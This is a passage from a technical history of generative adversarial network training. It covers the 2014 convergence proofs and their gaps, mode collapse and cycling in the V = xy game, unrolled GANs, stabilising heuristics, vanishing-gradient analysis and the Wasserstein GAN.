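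| V averages over the whole of both distributions | Minibatches from a finite dataset estimate V | The best D for the sample is the best D for the distributions |
| The generator minimises V | In most experiments, it minimises −log D(G(z)) | An optimal D makes the generator descend the JSD |

The reviewers noticed the gap before publication. One NIPS reviewer objected that convexity is lost in the kinds of networks used in practice, and concluded that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". The authors agreed that their proof was about functions, and said it was meant to show that the criterion was sensible. They compared it to proofs that noise-contrastive estimation has its optimum at the true distribution, which researchers accept even though a real network may get stuck elsewhere.

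This defends Theorem 1 better than it defends Proposition 2, which is about reaching the solution. The conference version goes further than the June version, stating that "the proofs do not apply" because training adjusts the generator's weights and not p_g. But a few pages earlier, it still says it will show that Algorithm 1 optimises V.

Another reviewer asked about the problem of ever-smaller improvements, which the previous section illustrated with a coin. The authors answered with standard conditions from convex optimisation. With exact gradients, a constant learning rate works if it is below a limit that depends on the curvature of the objective. With minibatches, the learning rate can fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. This settles the reviewer's question for the idealised problem, but the authors added the assumption that D keeps up with G, which Algorithm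 1 does not guarantee.

*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) describes a further difficulty that arises with finite samples. If the discriminator's loss depends only on its values at the sampled points, discriminators that agree at those points have the same loss, even if they differ everywhere else. But the generator learns from the slope of D at each of its samples, which depends on D's values nearby. The objective alone does not determine that slope, which also depends on the discriminator's architecture and on how training proceeds. The 2014 analysis includes neither of these factors.

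### A step against an outdated discriminator

The most important of these departures is that D does not stay optimal as the generator changes. When D is optimal, the generator's gradient computed with D held fixed is the true gradient of C, as the previous section showed. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) states this as a theorem for a general class of adversarial objectives. It stresses that the result holds only for an optimal adversary, and that otherwise the error in the gradient cannot be quantified.

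In the coin example, suppose D is the best response to a generator that produces heads 90% of the time. D then assigns heads a 0.357 probability of being real and tails 0.833. If the generator now produces heads only 40% of the time, it should produce more heads to match the fair coin. But the outdated discriminator still rates tails as more likely to be real, so its gradient pushes the generator to produce even fewer heads.

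If the generator follows this gradient from q = 0.4 to q = 0.3, V falls from −1.858 to −1.993, so the step appears to succeed. But C, the value of V when D is optimal for the current generator, rises from −1.376 to −1.344. The step has widened the gap between V and C from 0.482 to 0.648, which is the kind of failure Goodfellow warned of in December 2014.

The example changes the generator's probabilities directly and uses exact averages, so only the discriminator's lag causes the wrong step. If the discriminator had caught up, the slope of V at q = 0.4 would be −0.205 instead of 1.350, and a small step would move q back towards ½. If the discriminator catches up only after the generator has overshot, the two players may repeat the mistake in the opposite direction.

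### The Helvetica scenario

A lagging discriminator can also reduce the variety of what the generator produces. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training G too much without updating D, to avoid "the Helvetica scenario", in which G maps too many values of z to the same x. The name comes from the pilot episode of *Look Around You*, a BBC television series, according to the Oppedahl blog's *The Helvetica Scenario*. Researchers now usually call the problem mode collapse.

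If D never changes, the collapse minimizes the generator's loss. Each noise value z contributes its own term to the loss, and that term depends only on D(G(z)), so the loss is lowest when the generator sends every z to whichever x has the highest D(x). This holds for both versions of the loss, because both fall as D(G(z)) rises and neither contains a term that rewards variety.

The variety of the generator's output depends on how the discriminator responds to repetition. When the generator produces one image too often, p_g becomes large at that image and the optimal D becomes small, so the generator can score better with other images. Algorithm 1 limits the risk of repetition by allowing only one generator step before D trains again, but the risk remains because a single discriminator step may not change D enough.

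### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow copied the settings for his first GAN from earlier work on classifiers. He told Bauman he was incredibly lucky that they worked at once, since new networks often require trying dozens of combinations of settings.

For the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and his colleagues trained GANs on MNIST, the Toronto Face Database (TFD) and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their discriminators used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On CIFAR-10 they tried both fully connected networks and a generator and discriminator that used convolutions, operations that apply the same small filter across an image.

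A GAN provides samples but no density, so the likelihood of test images cannot be calculated directly. "Generative Adversarial Nets" estimates it with a Parzen window, which centres a Gaussian of width σ on each generated sample in a set and uses the average of these Gaussians as an approximation of p_g. The paper chooses σ by its performance on validation data, then reports the average log-density of the test images in nats, where higher is better. The values can be positive because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

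| Model | MNIST | TFD |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 138 ± 2 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 ± 1.6 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 ± 1.1 | 1890 ± 29 |
| Adversarial nets | 225 ± 2 | 2057 ± 26 |

The GAN had the highest estimated log-likelihood on MNIST and the second highest on TFD, where it trailed the leader by less than the combined standard error. Goodfellow and colleagues cautioned that this method of estimating likelihood had fairly high variance and performed poorly in high-dimensional spaces, but they knew of no better one.

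*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) tested the Parzen estimate on a model whose true log-likelihood could be calculated, a Gaussian fitted to 6 by 6 pixel patches from CIFAR-10. Even with a very large number of samples, the estimate remained far from the true value. MNIST images have far more dimensions than these patches, and researchers commonly used only 10,000 samples.

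Theis and colleagues showed on MNIST that the inaccurate estimate can also rank models in the wrong order. Real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243. They then used k-means, a simple method of grouping data, to reduce the training set to 10,000 average images, and built a model that picks one of these at random. It scored 313, far above the real data and higher than any other model. Its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it can never produce an image outside its list.

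The k-means result arises because a Parzen window gives higher scores to samples that lie close to the test images, pixel by pixel. The average of many similar digits tends to lie closer to a new digit than any individual handwritten example does, so averaging can raise the score. Theis and colleagues concluded that researchers should generally avoid the measure. The GAN's lead of 225 to 214 on MNIST therefore does not show that it had learned the distribution of digits better than the other models.

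Goodfellow and colleagues also published generated images, which they drew at random without selecting the best, and did not claim that these were better than samples from existing methods. They placed the most similar training image beside some of them to show that the generator had not memorised the data. Theis and colleagues found this check weak as well. When they shifted CIFAR-10 images by only two pixels, the nearest training image by pixel distance was often no longer the original, so a model that stored slightly shifted copies of its training set could pass the test. They also pointed out that a model might produce only a small fraction of all plausible images, and that nobody could detect this by looking at samples.

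## 2015 and 2016: oscillation, mode collapse and the first remedies

In 2015 and 2016, researchers training GANs on larger images and datasets found evidence of the oscillation that Goodfellow had suspected in December 2014.

### Cycling and partial collapse in larger networks

Early attempts to scale GANs up with convolutional networks mostly failed. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015), Radford, Metz and Chintala described DCGAN, a family of designs that trained stably on several datasets. Their generator turned 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel image. They trained it on about 3 million photographs of bedrooms and, separately, on 350,000 faces.

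Radford and colleagues stabilised training partly through batch normalisation, which rescales the input to each unit so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 across the minibatch. This kept deep generators from collapsing all samples to a single point, which they called a common failure. Applying it to every layer made the samples oscillate, so they left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.

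The other choice was the momentum setting in Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and follows a running average of recent gradients. Training oscillated at the usual setting of 0.9, which averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Lowering it to 0.5, which averages over roughly the last two, helped to stabilise training. A plausible reason is that each network computed its older gradients against an opponent that had since changed.

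DCGAN reduced the instability, but in longer runs some of the networks' filters still collapsed to "a single oscillating mode". In his 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow called non-convergence the largest problem facing GANs. Training often moved from one kind of sample to another without settling. He wrote that complete mode collapse was rare but partial collapse was common. A generator would repeat the same colours and textures in many images, or produce several views of the same dog. This limited GANs to tasks where a few good outputs were enough, such as drawing a picture to match a caption.

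### Eight clusters on a ring

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) showed the cycling on two-dimensional data drawn from eight Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. Neighbouring centres are about 1.53 apart, or 77 standard deviations, so almost no data lie between the clusters. A correct generator would put an eighth of its samples in each cluster. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units, the discriminator had one hidden layer, and training alternated between the two networks.

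With ordinary training, the generator put most of its samples in one cluster at a time and moved around the ring from cluster to cluster without settling. When Metz and colleagues trained the same networks with their own method, unrolling, the generator soon covered all eight clusters. The generator could therefore represent the data, and the ordinary training caused the failure. The non-saturating loss did not cause it, because the generator minimised V itself in this experiment.

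They saw the same pattern when a recurrent generator drew images of handwritten digits one column at a time. Under ordinary training, the generator collapsed and then cycled through a series of digit-like blobs.

### The game V = xy

In the simplest game where gradient play cycles, the minimiser controls one number, x, the maximiser controls another, y, and V = xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If either player moves alone from there, V stays at 0, so neither can gain by moving. Goodfellow set this game as an exercise in his tutorial and solved it for infinitely small steps.

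The slope of V in x is y, and its slope in y is x. In continuous time, the minimiser therefore moves at the rate dx/dt = −y and the maximiser at dy/dt = x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. The distance stays constant, and the players circle the equilibrium forever:

x(t) = x(0) cos t − y(0) sin t, y(t) = x(0) sin t + y(0) cos t.

Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, found that the game V = xy arises in a very small GAN. Suppose the data are numbers with mean μ, and the generator adds a constant b to noise with mean 0. The discriminator gives each number s a score ws instead of a probability, and V is the average score of real numbers minus the average score of generated ones. Then V = w(μ − b), which is xy with x = μ − b and y = w.

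If the data have mean 3 and the generator starts at 2, the discriminator learns a positive w, because larger numbers are more likely to be real, so the generator raises b. When b reaches 3, w is still positive, so the generator overshoots. w starts to fall only once b is above 3. This is the outdated discriminator problem from the previous section, and it repeats in alternating directions.

Computers take steps of finite size h. With simultaneous steps, both players use the old values: x becomes x − hy and y becomes y + hx. The new squared distance is

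(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1, the players are about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium after 100 steps. At h = 0.01, 1,000 steps cover the same stretch of continuous time and multiply the distance by only 1.05, but no choice of step size can reduce it. The geometry is simple: each step runs along a tangent to the circle, and a tangent leads outside it.

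With alternating steps, the minimiser moves first, to x′ = x − hy, and the maximiser replies to the new value, moving to y′ = y + hx′. This small change keeps the quantity x² + y² − hxy constant. To check, substitute x = x′ + hy, which gives

x² + y² − hxy = x′² + y² + hx′y.

Then substitute y = y′ − hx′ on the right:

x′² + y² + hx′y = x′² + y′² − hx′y′.

The last expression is the original quantity at the new position, so the update leaves that quantity unchanged. For h below 2, the points where it has a given value form an ellipse around the equilibrium, and the players stay on that ellipse without converging to the equilibrium or diverging from it. At h = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, with its long axis 5% longer than its short one.

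The difference is easiest to see with a large step, so the table shows both methods starting from x = 1, y = 0 with h = 1.

| Round | Simultaneous (x, y) | Alternating (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved the general version, in which each player controls many numbers and V is linear in each player's choice. They point out that alternating steps amount to leapfrog integration, a method physicists use to simulate systems that conserve energy, such as planetary orbits.

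The six alternating positions in the table average to (0, 0), the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that, for V = xy, the average of all alternating positions so far approaches the equilibrium, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The average of the simultaneous positions diverges. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, proved the same rate for the average in games like matching pennies, where the players adjust the probabilities of their moves and every move has a positive probability at equilibrium. They describe it as the first proof that alternation improves on simultaneous steps when the strategies are constrained. These results are of limited use for a GAN because averaging the weights of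 several generators does not, in general, produce a generator that mixes their outputs.

In 2016 Goodfellow preferred one simultaneous step per network, even though simultaneous steps move away from the equilibrium when V = xy. A real GAN has a different value function, so this result may not apply to it. Other practitioners mostly alternated, according to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). One practical reason, mentioned by Bailey and colleagues, is that alternation needs no extra memory to hold the previous weights.

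### Minimax, maximin and the highest-rated point

V = xy explains cycling but not why the generator puts nearly all its samples in one cluster. Goodfellow suggested that this results from the order in which the networks move. In the minimax game, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds, so if the generator repeats one image, the discriminator learns to reject it. In the maximin game, the discriminator moves first, and the generator's best response is to map every z to the single point that the discriminator rates highest. Gradient steps favour neither order, because each network's update treats the other network as fixed. Goodfellow wrote that researchers use gradient steps hoping for minimax behaviour but often get maximin behaviour.

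Several papers had asserted that the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is to produce only the point that the discriminator rates highest. Barnett (2018) proved this in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, assuming a continuous discriminator and a closed and bounded data space, which ensure that a highest-rated point exists.

In the idealised game, the minimax and maximin orders have the same value but allow different generators. The minimax order requires p_g = p_data. In the maximin order, the discriminator's best strategy is to return ½ everywhere, and every generator is then a best reply, including one that always produces the same image.

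Metz and colleagues described a cycle in which the generator moves as much of its output as it can to the point the discriminator rates highest, the discriminator lowers its rating there, and the generator shifts its output to another point. They compared this cycle to the game of matching pennies, in which gradient play with a fixed step size is known not to converge.

In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) offered an explanation for why a collapsed generator stays collapsed. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so nothing in its gradient pushes similar samples apart. Once all samples coincide, the discriminator learns to reject that point, but the identical samples receive identical gradients, so they move around together indefinitely.

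Goodfellow offered the maximin explanation only as a possibility, and no experiment of the period isolated it. It does fit the ring experiment closely.

### The choice of divergence

Another explanation, common at the time, was that the JSD caused the missing modes. When a model is too simple for the data, the result of minimising the KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For example, if a single Gaussian has to fit two separate clusters, minimising KL(p_data‖p_model), as maximum likelihood does, spreads it over both clusters and the gap between them, while minimising KL(p_model‖p_data) places it on one cluster and ignores the other. The JSD behaves somewhat more like the second, which seemed to explain both why GANs produced sharp images and why they left out modes. Goodfellow himself had once believed that this explained the sharp images.

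Training a GAN for maximum likelihood instead would test it. Goodfellow had worked out in 2014 how to change the generator's loss for this purpose. If the loss on each generated sample x is f(x), the gradient of the average loss is the average of f(x) ∇log p_g(x) over generated samples, where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The gradient of KL(p_data‖p_g) is the average of −∇log p_g(x) over real data. The two agree if f(x) = −p_data(x)/p_g(x), because weighting generated samples by p_data/p_g turns an average over them into an average over real data. For an optimal discriminator D, this ratio equals D/(1 − D), so the loss is −exp(u), where u is the discriminator's logit.

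The drawback is high variance. The slope of this cost has size exp(u), which is about 0.01 for a sample with D = 0.01 and 9 for a sample with D = 0.9. If a minibatch holds 99 samples with D = 0.01 and one with D = 0.9, the single good sample provides about 90% of the total slope. Early in training, good samples appear only by chance, so the total slope varies greatly from one minibatch to the next.

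By 2016, researchers could train GANs to approximately maximise likelihood, and Goodfellow noted that these GANs still produced sharp images and covered only a few modes. He also observed that GANs often covered fewer modes than their networks could represent. Even minimising KL(p_model‖p_data) should not cause this, since that divergence is lowest when the model covers as many modes as it can. He concluded that collapse came from a defect in the training procedure.

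The first piece of evidence has a weakness, because the new loss matches maximum likelihood only when the discriminator is optimal, and in practice it is not. But for a fixed discriminator, −exp(u) is also lowest when every sample sits at the point the discriminator rates highest, so changing the loss does not remove the incentive to collapse.

### Unrolling the discriminator

If the generator collapses because it treats the discriminator as fixed, one remedy is to let its gradient take account of the discriminator's reply. This is what unrolling does. Before each generator update, Metz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

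1. Starting from the current discriminator, compute K further training steps against the current generator.
2. Evaluate V with the discriminator that results.
3. Backpropagate through V and through all K steps to find how V depends on the generator's weights, and update the generator.
4. Discard the K steps and give the real discriminator one ordinary update.

The generator's gradient then has two parts. The first is the usual gradient, computed as if the unrolled discriminator were fixed. The second measures how the discriminator's K steps would change if the generator changed. If the generator moves towards a single point, those steps lower the rating of that point, so the second part opposes the move. Taking k discriminator steps per generator step, as in Algorithm 1, gives only the first part. At K = 0 the method is ordinary GAN training. As K grows without limit, the unrolled discriminator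 reaches at least a local optimum and the second part vanishes, for the same reason that an optimal discriminator gives the true gradient of C.

For V = xy, one unrolled step of size h takes the maximiser from y to y + hx, so the minimiser's objective becomes x(y + hx) = xy + hx². Its slope in x is y + 2hx, and the extra term 2hx pulls x towards 0. With h = 0.1 and simultaneous steps, the distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.6 times its starting value after 100 steps, whereas ordinary steps would increase it to 1.64 times that value.

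Metz and colleagues also tested larger problems. In one, each image combined three random MNIST digits, one per colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They counted how many of these the generator produced in 25,600 samples. In another, the digits had random colours, and they compared the distributions of real and generated colours. For each of a set of CIFAR-10 training images, they searched for the noise vector that best reproduced it. A large error suggests that the generator has dropped that kind of image.

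| Measure | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit combinations produced, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Digit combinations produced, discriminator half the generator's size | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |
| JSD between real and generated colours, largest networks | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Mean squared error on CIFAR-10 training images | 0.0231 | 0.0195 | 0.0200 | 0.0181 |

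Ten unrolling steps gave better results than none in every row of the table, most clearly where the discriminator was weak. With networks of a more normal size, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations even without unrolling. A single step made the colours worse, and Metz and colleagues suspected that new oscillations were the cause. On CIFAR-10 they saw no obvious difference in image quality between the four settings, so looking at samples would not have revealed the missing variety.

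A further experiment on the ring tested whether the second part of the gradient was needed. Training became stable at three unrolled steps with or without it. On this easy problem, it was apparently enough to train the generator against a discriminator that had caught up. When the generator received five updates for each of the discriminator's, so that the discriminator fell behind, training succeeded with five unrolled steps if the second part was included but needed ten if it was not. The ring result is therefore good evidence that a lagging discriminator causes collapse, and weaker evidence that the generator has to account for how the discriminator will respond.

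The computation needed for each training step grows in proportion to K. By the end of 2016, nobody had scaled the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

### The techniques of Salimans and colleagues

Salimans and colleagues proposed several cheaper changes earlier in 2016. They called them heuristics and hoped that some might later lead to formal guarantees.

Feature matching trains the generator to minimise the squared distance between the average of f(x) over real data and its average over generated samples, where f(x) is the activations in one of the discriminator's middle layers when its input is x. The discriminator trains as usual, so its layers keep learning features that separate real from generated images. The first GAN also grew out of the idea of checking statistics of the output. With feature matching, the generator can no longer minimise its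 loss by producing only the image the discriminator rates highest, unless that image's features happen to equal the real-data average. Salimans and colleagues found that feature matching worked in cases where ordinary GAN training became unstable. Its MNIST samples did not look good, but it was the better choice for training a classifier from a few labelled examples.

Minibatch discrimination addresses collapse by letting the discriminator compare samples. For each image in a minibatch, an extra layer computes several short lists of numbers from the image's features. For each list, it measures the distance d to the corresponding list for every image in the minibatch, converts each distance to a closeness exp(−d), and adds up the closenesses. In a minibatch of 100 identical images, every closeness is 1 and each sum reaches its maximum of 100. The discriminator receives these sums along with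 the image's features, so it can reject a convincing image because the others look too much like it. The gradient then pushes similar samples apart.

Paid annotators who had to tell images generated with this technique from real ones were right 52.4% of the time on MNIST digits, barely better than guessing, and 78.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. The researchers were right more than 95% of the time on CIFAR-10.

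Historical averaging adds to each player's loss the squared distance between its current weights and the average of all its past weights. In V = xy the average position lies near the centre of the orbit, so the extra term pulls the players inwards. Salimans and colleagues reported that it found the equilibrium in small games of this type where gradient descent only orbited. Metz and colleagues tried a related idea on the ring of Gaussians, training the generator against a group of recent discriminators instead of only the latest one, and saw no visible gain in stability. When the group included older discriminators, training became less stable, possibly because the generator could exploit the errors of discriminators that were no longer being updated.

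One-sided label smoothing trains the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real images and leaves the target for generated images at 0. This discourages extreme confidence, and Goodfellow preferred it to deliberately weakening the discriminator. The optimal discriminator becomes 0.9 D\*, where D\* is the optimum without smoothing. This factor only adds a constant to −log D, so the generator's gradient under the non-saturating loss stays the same.

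Smoothing both targets to 0.9 and 0.1 would make the best discriminator 0.1 + 0.8D\*, which never falls below 0.1. If a poor sample improves so that D\* rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the generator's loss falls by 0.69 with one-sided smoothing but by 0.008 with two-sided smoothing. Salimans and colleagues therefore warned that nothing would push bad samples towards the data. Goodfellow's tutorial also claims that two-sided smoothing creates a false peak in D where the generator wrongly concentrates its samples. The formula does not support this, because 0.1 + 0.8D\* rises and falls exactly where D\* does.

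"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" revised batch normalisation, which makes each generated image depend on the others in its minibatch. Goodfellow showed one minibatch in which every image had an orange tint and another in which every image was green. The revised version, virtual batch normalisation, reduces this dependence by computing the mean and variance from the image itself and a fixed set of reference examples.

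To compare the techniques, Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception score. It is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each generated image to one class and the images together cover many classes. On CIFAR-10 they started from a model that combined most of their techniques with class labels, and removed one ingredient at a time. Removing minibatch discrimination lowered the score most, even more than removing the labels, and adding historical averaging did not make up for it. Removing label smoothing caused a smaller but noticeable drop. The score cannot detect collapse within a class, since a generator that produced only one convincing picture per class would still score very well.

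On ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, an unmodified DCGAN learned colours and textures but no objects. With the new techniques, the generator produced recognisable fur, eyes and noses, but combined them into animals with impossible anatomy.

At the end of 2016, Goodfellow wrote that there was no theoretical argument that GAN games should or should not converge when the players update the weights of deep networks.

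## 2017: whether training reduces a distance between distributions

The 2014 proof suggests training a GAN by bringing the discriminator close to its optimum, then updating the generator to reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) traced this to the JSD. By the 2014 formula, the discriminator's loss cannot fall below 2 log 2 − 2 JSD. When Arjovsky and Bottou trained a discriminator to convergence, its loss fell to zero, which implies that the JSD was at its maximum, log 2.

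### Thin sets and perfect discriminators

A DCGAN generator turns 100 random numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which can be treated as a point in a 12,288-dimensional space. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the outputs of such a network lie on a countable collection of smooth surfaces, or manifolds, with no more dimensions than the noise. Together these surfaces have zero volume in the space of images, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness has zero volume in a room. The proof relies on the structure of neural networks, because some continuous functions, such as Peano's space-filling curve, map a line onto a whole square. Arjovsky and Bottou had no proof for real images, but they cited strong evidence that these also concentrate on a low-dimensional surface.

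Two such surfaces could coincide over some region, but almost any small random shift would end the overlap. Two curves in a plane that share a stretch, for instance, would then only cross at isolated points or miss each other. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the surfaces do not line up in this way, and each distribution is spread smoothly over its own surface, the points where the surfaces meet have probability zero under both distributions. A perfect discriminator then exists, with D = 1 for almost every real image and D = 0 for almost every generated one. The JSD is exactly log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, however close together the surfaces lie.

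A generator that minimises the saturating loss learns nothing from a perfect discriminator. D cannot go below 0, so a sample with D = 0 is at a minimum of D, where the slope is zero. For a discriminator that is only nearly perfect, Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the size of the generator's gradient is less than

M · ε/(1 − ε).

Here ε limits the sum of the errors in D's value and slope at any point, compared with the perfect discriminator. M limits how strongly the generated samples respond to the generator's weights, as a root mean square over the noise z. Each sample's contribution to the gradient is the slope of D at that sample, multiplied by the sample's response to the weights and divided by 1 − D. The perfect discriminator has value 0 and slope 0 at generated samples, so the slope of D there is at most ε and 1 − D is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 the gradient is below 0.111M, and with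 ε = 0.001 it is below about 0.001M.

The bound assumes that as the outputs of D approach the correct values, its slope also approaches zero. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so a network could classify almost perfectly and still be steep at the generated samples. The theorem therefore needed an experimental check.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data). At each stage they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes within 50 iterations, even against the 25-epoch generator, whose samples already looked good. The gradient of the saturating loss shrank by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 iterations of discriminator training.

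The experiment confirms that this gradient vanishes for a realistic generator. It is weaker evidence that the two distributions lie on separate thin sets, because a classifier can also separate distributions that overlap everywhere. For example, if two bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centres 20 apart, the best classifier makes about one mistake in 10²³ samples.

### The divergence behind the non-saturating loss

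Most GANs minimised −log D, to which the bound does not apply. Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what this loss minimises when the discriminator is optimal. Let p₀ be the generator's current density and D\* the best discriminator against it. Hold D\* fixed while a small change in the weights turns p₀ into p_g. The loss splits into two parts:

−log D\* = −log[D\*/(1 − D\*)] − log(1 − D\*).

The second part is the saturating loss with its sign reversed. When the discriminator is optimal, the saturating loss has the same gradient as 2 JSD, so this part contributes the gradient of −2 JSD.

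For the first part, D\*/(1 − D\*) equals p_data/p₀, so its average over generated samples is the average of log(p₀/p_data). This differs from KL(p_g‖p_data) only by KL(p_g‖p₀). That last divergence has its minimum, zero, at p_g = p₀, so its gradient vanishes there. The first part therefore has the gradient of KL(p_g‖p_data), and the whole loss has the gradient of

KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2 JSD(p_data, p_g).

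The first part is the sum of the saturating and non-saturating losses, so it can also serve as a loss by itself. *Probability Functional Descent* (2019) derives this loss as a way to minimise KL(p_g‖p_data) and notes that it does not saturate either.

The minus sign worried Arjovsky and Bottou because minimising −2 JSD pushes the two distributions apart, which "seems like a fault in the update". Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that the sign is harmless. The whole expression, KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2 JSD, equals 2 KL(M‖p_data), where M is the even mixture of the two distributions, so it is never negative and is zero only when p_g = p_data. For the fair coin and a generator that produces 90% heads, KL(p_g‖p_data) is 0.368 and 2 JSD is 0.203. The difference, 0.165, is twice the KL divergence of the mixture (0.7, 0.3) from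 the fair coin. In the earlier example with three values, A, B and C, the non-saturating loss settled at q ≈ 0.68 because that value minimises 2 KL(M‖p_data).

Shannon and colleagues tested the result on a generator that could produce only a single Gaussian, while the data came from a mixture of two. The discriminator took five steps for each of the 4,000 generator steps. Training ended close to the minimum of the JSD with the saturating loss and close to the minimum of 2 KL(M‖p_data) with the non-saturating loss. In this small problem, where the distributions overlap, treating training as minimising a divergence correctly predicted where it would end.

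The formula also suggests why GANs drop modes. If the data fall evenly into two clusters and the generator reproduces one but omits the other, the divergence is only 0.26. If the generator covers both but places a small share of its samples where the data have zero probability, the divergence is infinite. Arjovsky and Bottou concluded that this asymmetry explains why GANs produce good-looking samples but omit parts of the data.

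The explanation is incomplete, because covering both clusters correctly would reduce the divergence to zero. Goodfellow's 2016 objection therefore still applies: the divergence can explain which modes a limited generator drops, but not why a generator that could represent all the data collapses. Shannon and colleagues also examined StyleGAN, a 2019 image generator trained with the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty. They compared its discriminator's outputs on real and generated images and found no substantial sign of dropped modes.

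### The infinite-variance theorem

The derivation assumes that both distributions have densities, which contradicts the idea that they lie on thin sets. If the distributions do not overlap, KL(p_g‖p_data) is infinite and has no gradient, so Arjovsky and Bottou analysed the non-saturating loss separately for that case.

The gradient of −log D at a generated sample is the slope of D divided by D, with a minus sign. Near a perfect discriminator, both the slope and D are close to zero, so small errors in either can change the ratio greatly. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled these errors as independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. The ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance. The mean of a thousand Cauchy draws varies as much as a single draw, so a larger minibatch would not make the updates steadier.

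This theorem assumes that the error in D is independent of the error in its slope, and that the errors at neighbouring points are independent of each other. Arjovsky and Bottou conceded that the first assumption is too strong. Gaussian noise around zero is also negative half the time, but a real discriminator cannot output a negative number. The slope of D divided by D equals (1 − D) times the slope of u, where u is the discriminator's logit. The small denominator cancels, so the gradient becomes very large only if the logit is very steep.

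The frozen generators provide better evidence of instability. As the new discriminator trained, the gradient of −log D grew quickly and became noisier, except for a generator that had already converged. Updates with these gradients noticeably lowered sample quality.

### The Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky and Bottou considered adding noise to the discriminator's inputs, which makes the two distributions overlap. Later in January 2017, *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the JSD with the Wasserstein-1 distance W, or earth mover's distance, which remains informative without overlap. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, W is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels.

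*From Approximation to Emergence* illustrates the difference with two point masses. Suppose every real example is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number t. All of the probability has to move a distance |t|, so W = |t|. The JSD is 0 if t = 0 and log 2 (about 0.693) otherwise. If the generator moves from t = 2 to t = 1, W falls from 2 to 1 while the JSD stays the same. Gradient descent on W therefore moves t towards 0 from any starting point, whereas gradient descent on the JSD leaves t where it is, because the gradient is zero whenever t is not 0.

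Arjovsky and colleagues used the example of two parallel lines a distance |θ| apart, for which W and the JSD take the same values as for the points. They also proved that, for feedforward networks with suitable noise, W changes continuously with the generator's weights and has a gradient almost everywhere, which is not guaranteed for the JSD.

Searching through all the ways of moving the earth is intractable, so they used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which expresses the distance as a maximum:

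W = the maximum over f of (average of f over real data − average of f over generated samples).

The function f may return any number, but it must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that its values at two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. Its slope therefore stays between −1 and 1. For the two point masses with t above 0, the best choice is f(x) = −x, which scores 0 − (−t) = t. Without the slope limit, f(x) = −1,000x would score 1,000t and steeper functions would score even higher, so there would be no maximum.

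A neural network called the critic takes the place of f. Each iteration of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Take five gradient steps that raise the critic's average score on real images minus its average score on generated ones, with minibatches of 64. After each step, clip every weight of the critic to the range from −0.01 to 0.01.
2. Take one generator step that raises the critic's average score on generated images.

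Clipping the critic's weights limits its slope to some constant K that depends on its architecture, so even the best critic could measure at most K times the Wasserstein distance. The unknown K changes the scale of the generator's gradient but not its direction.

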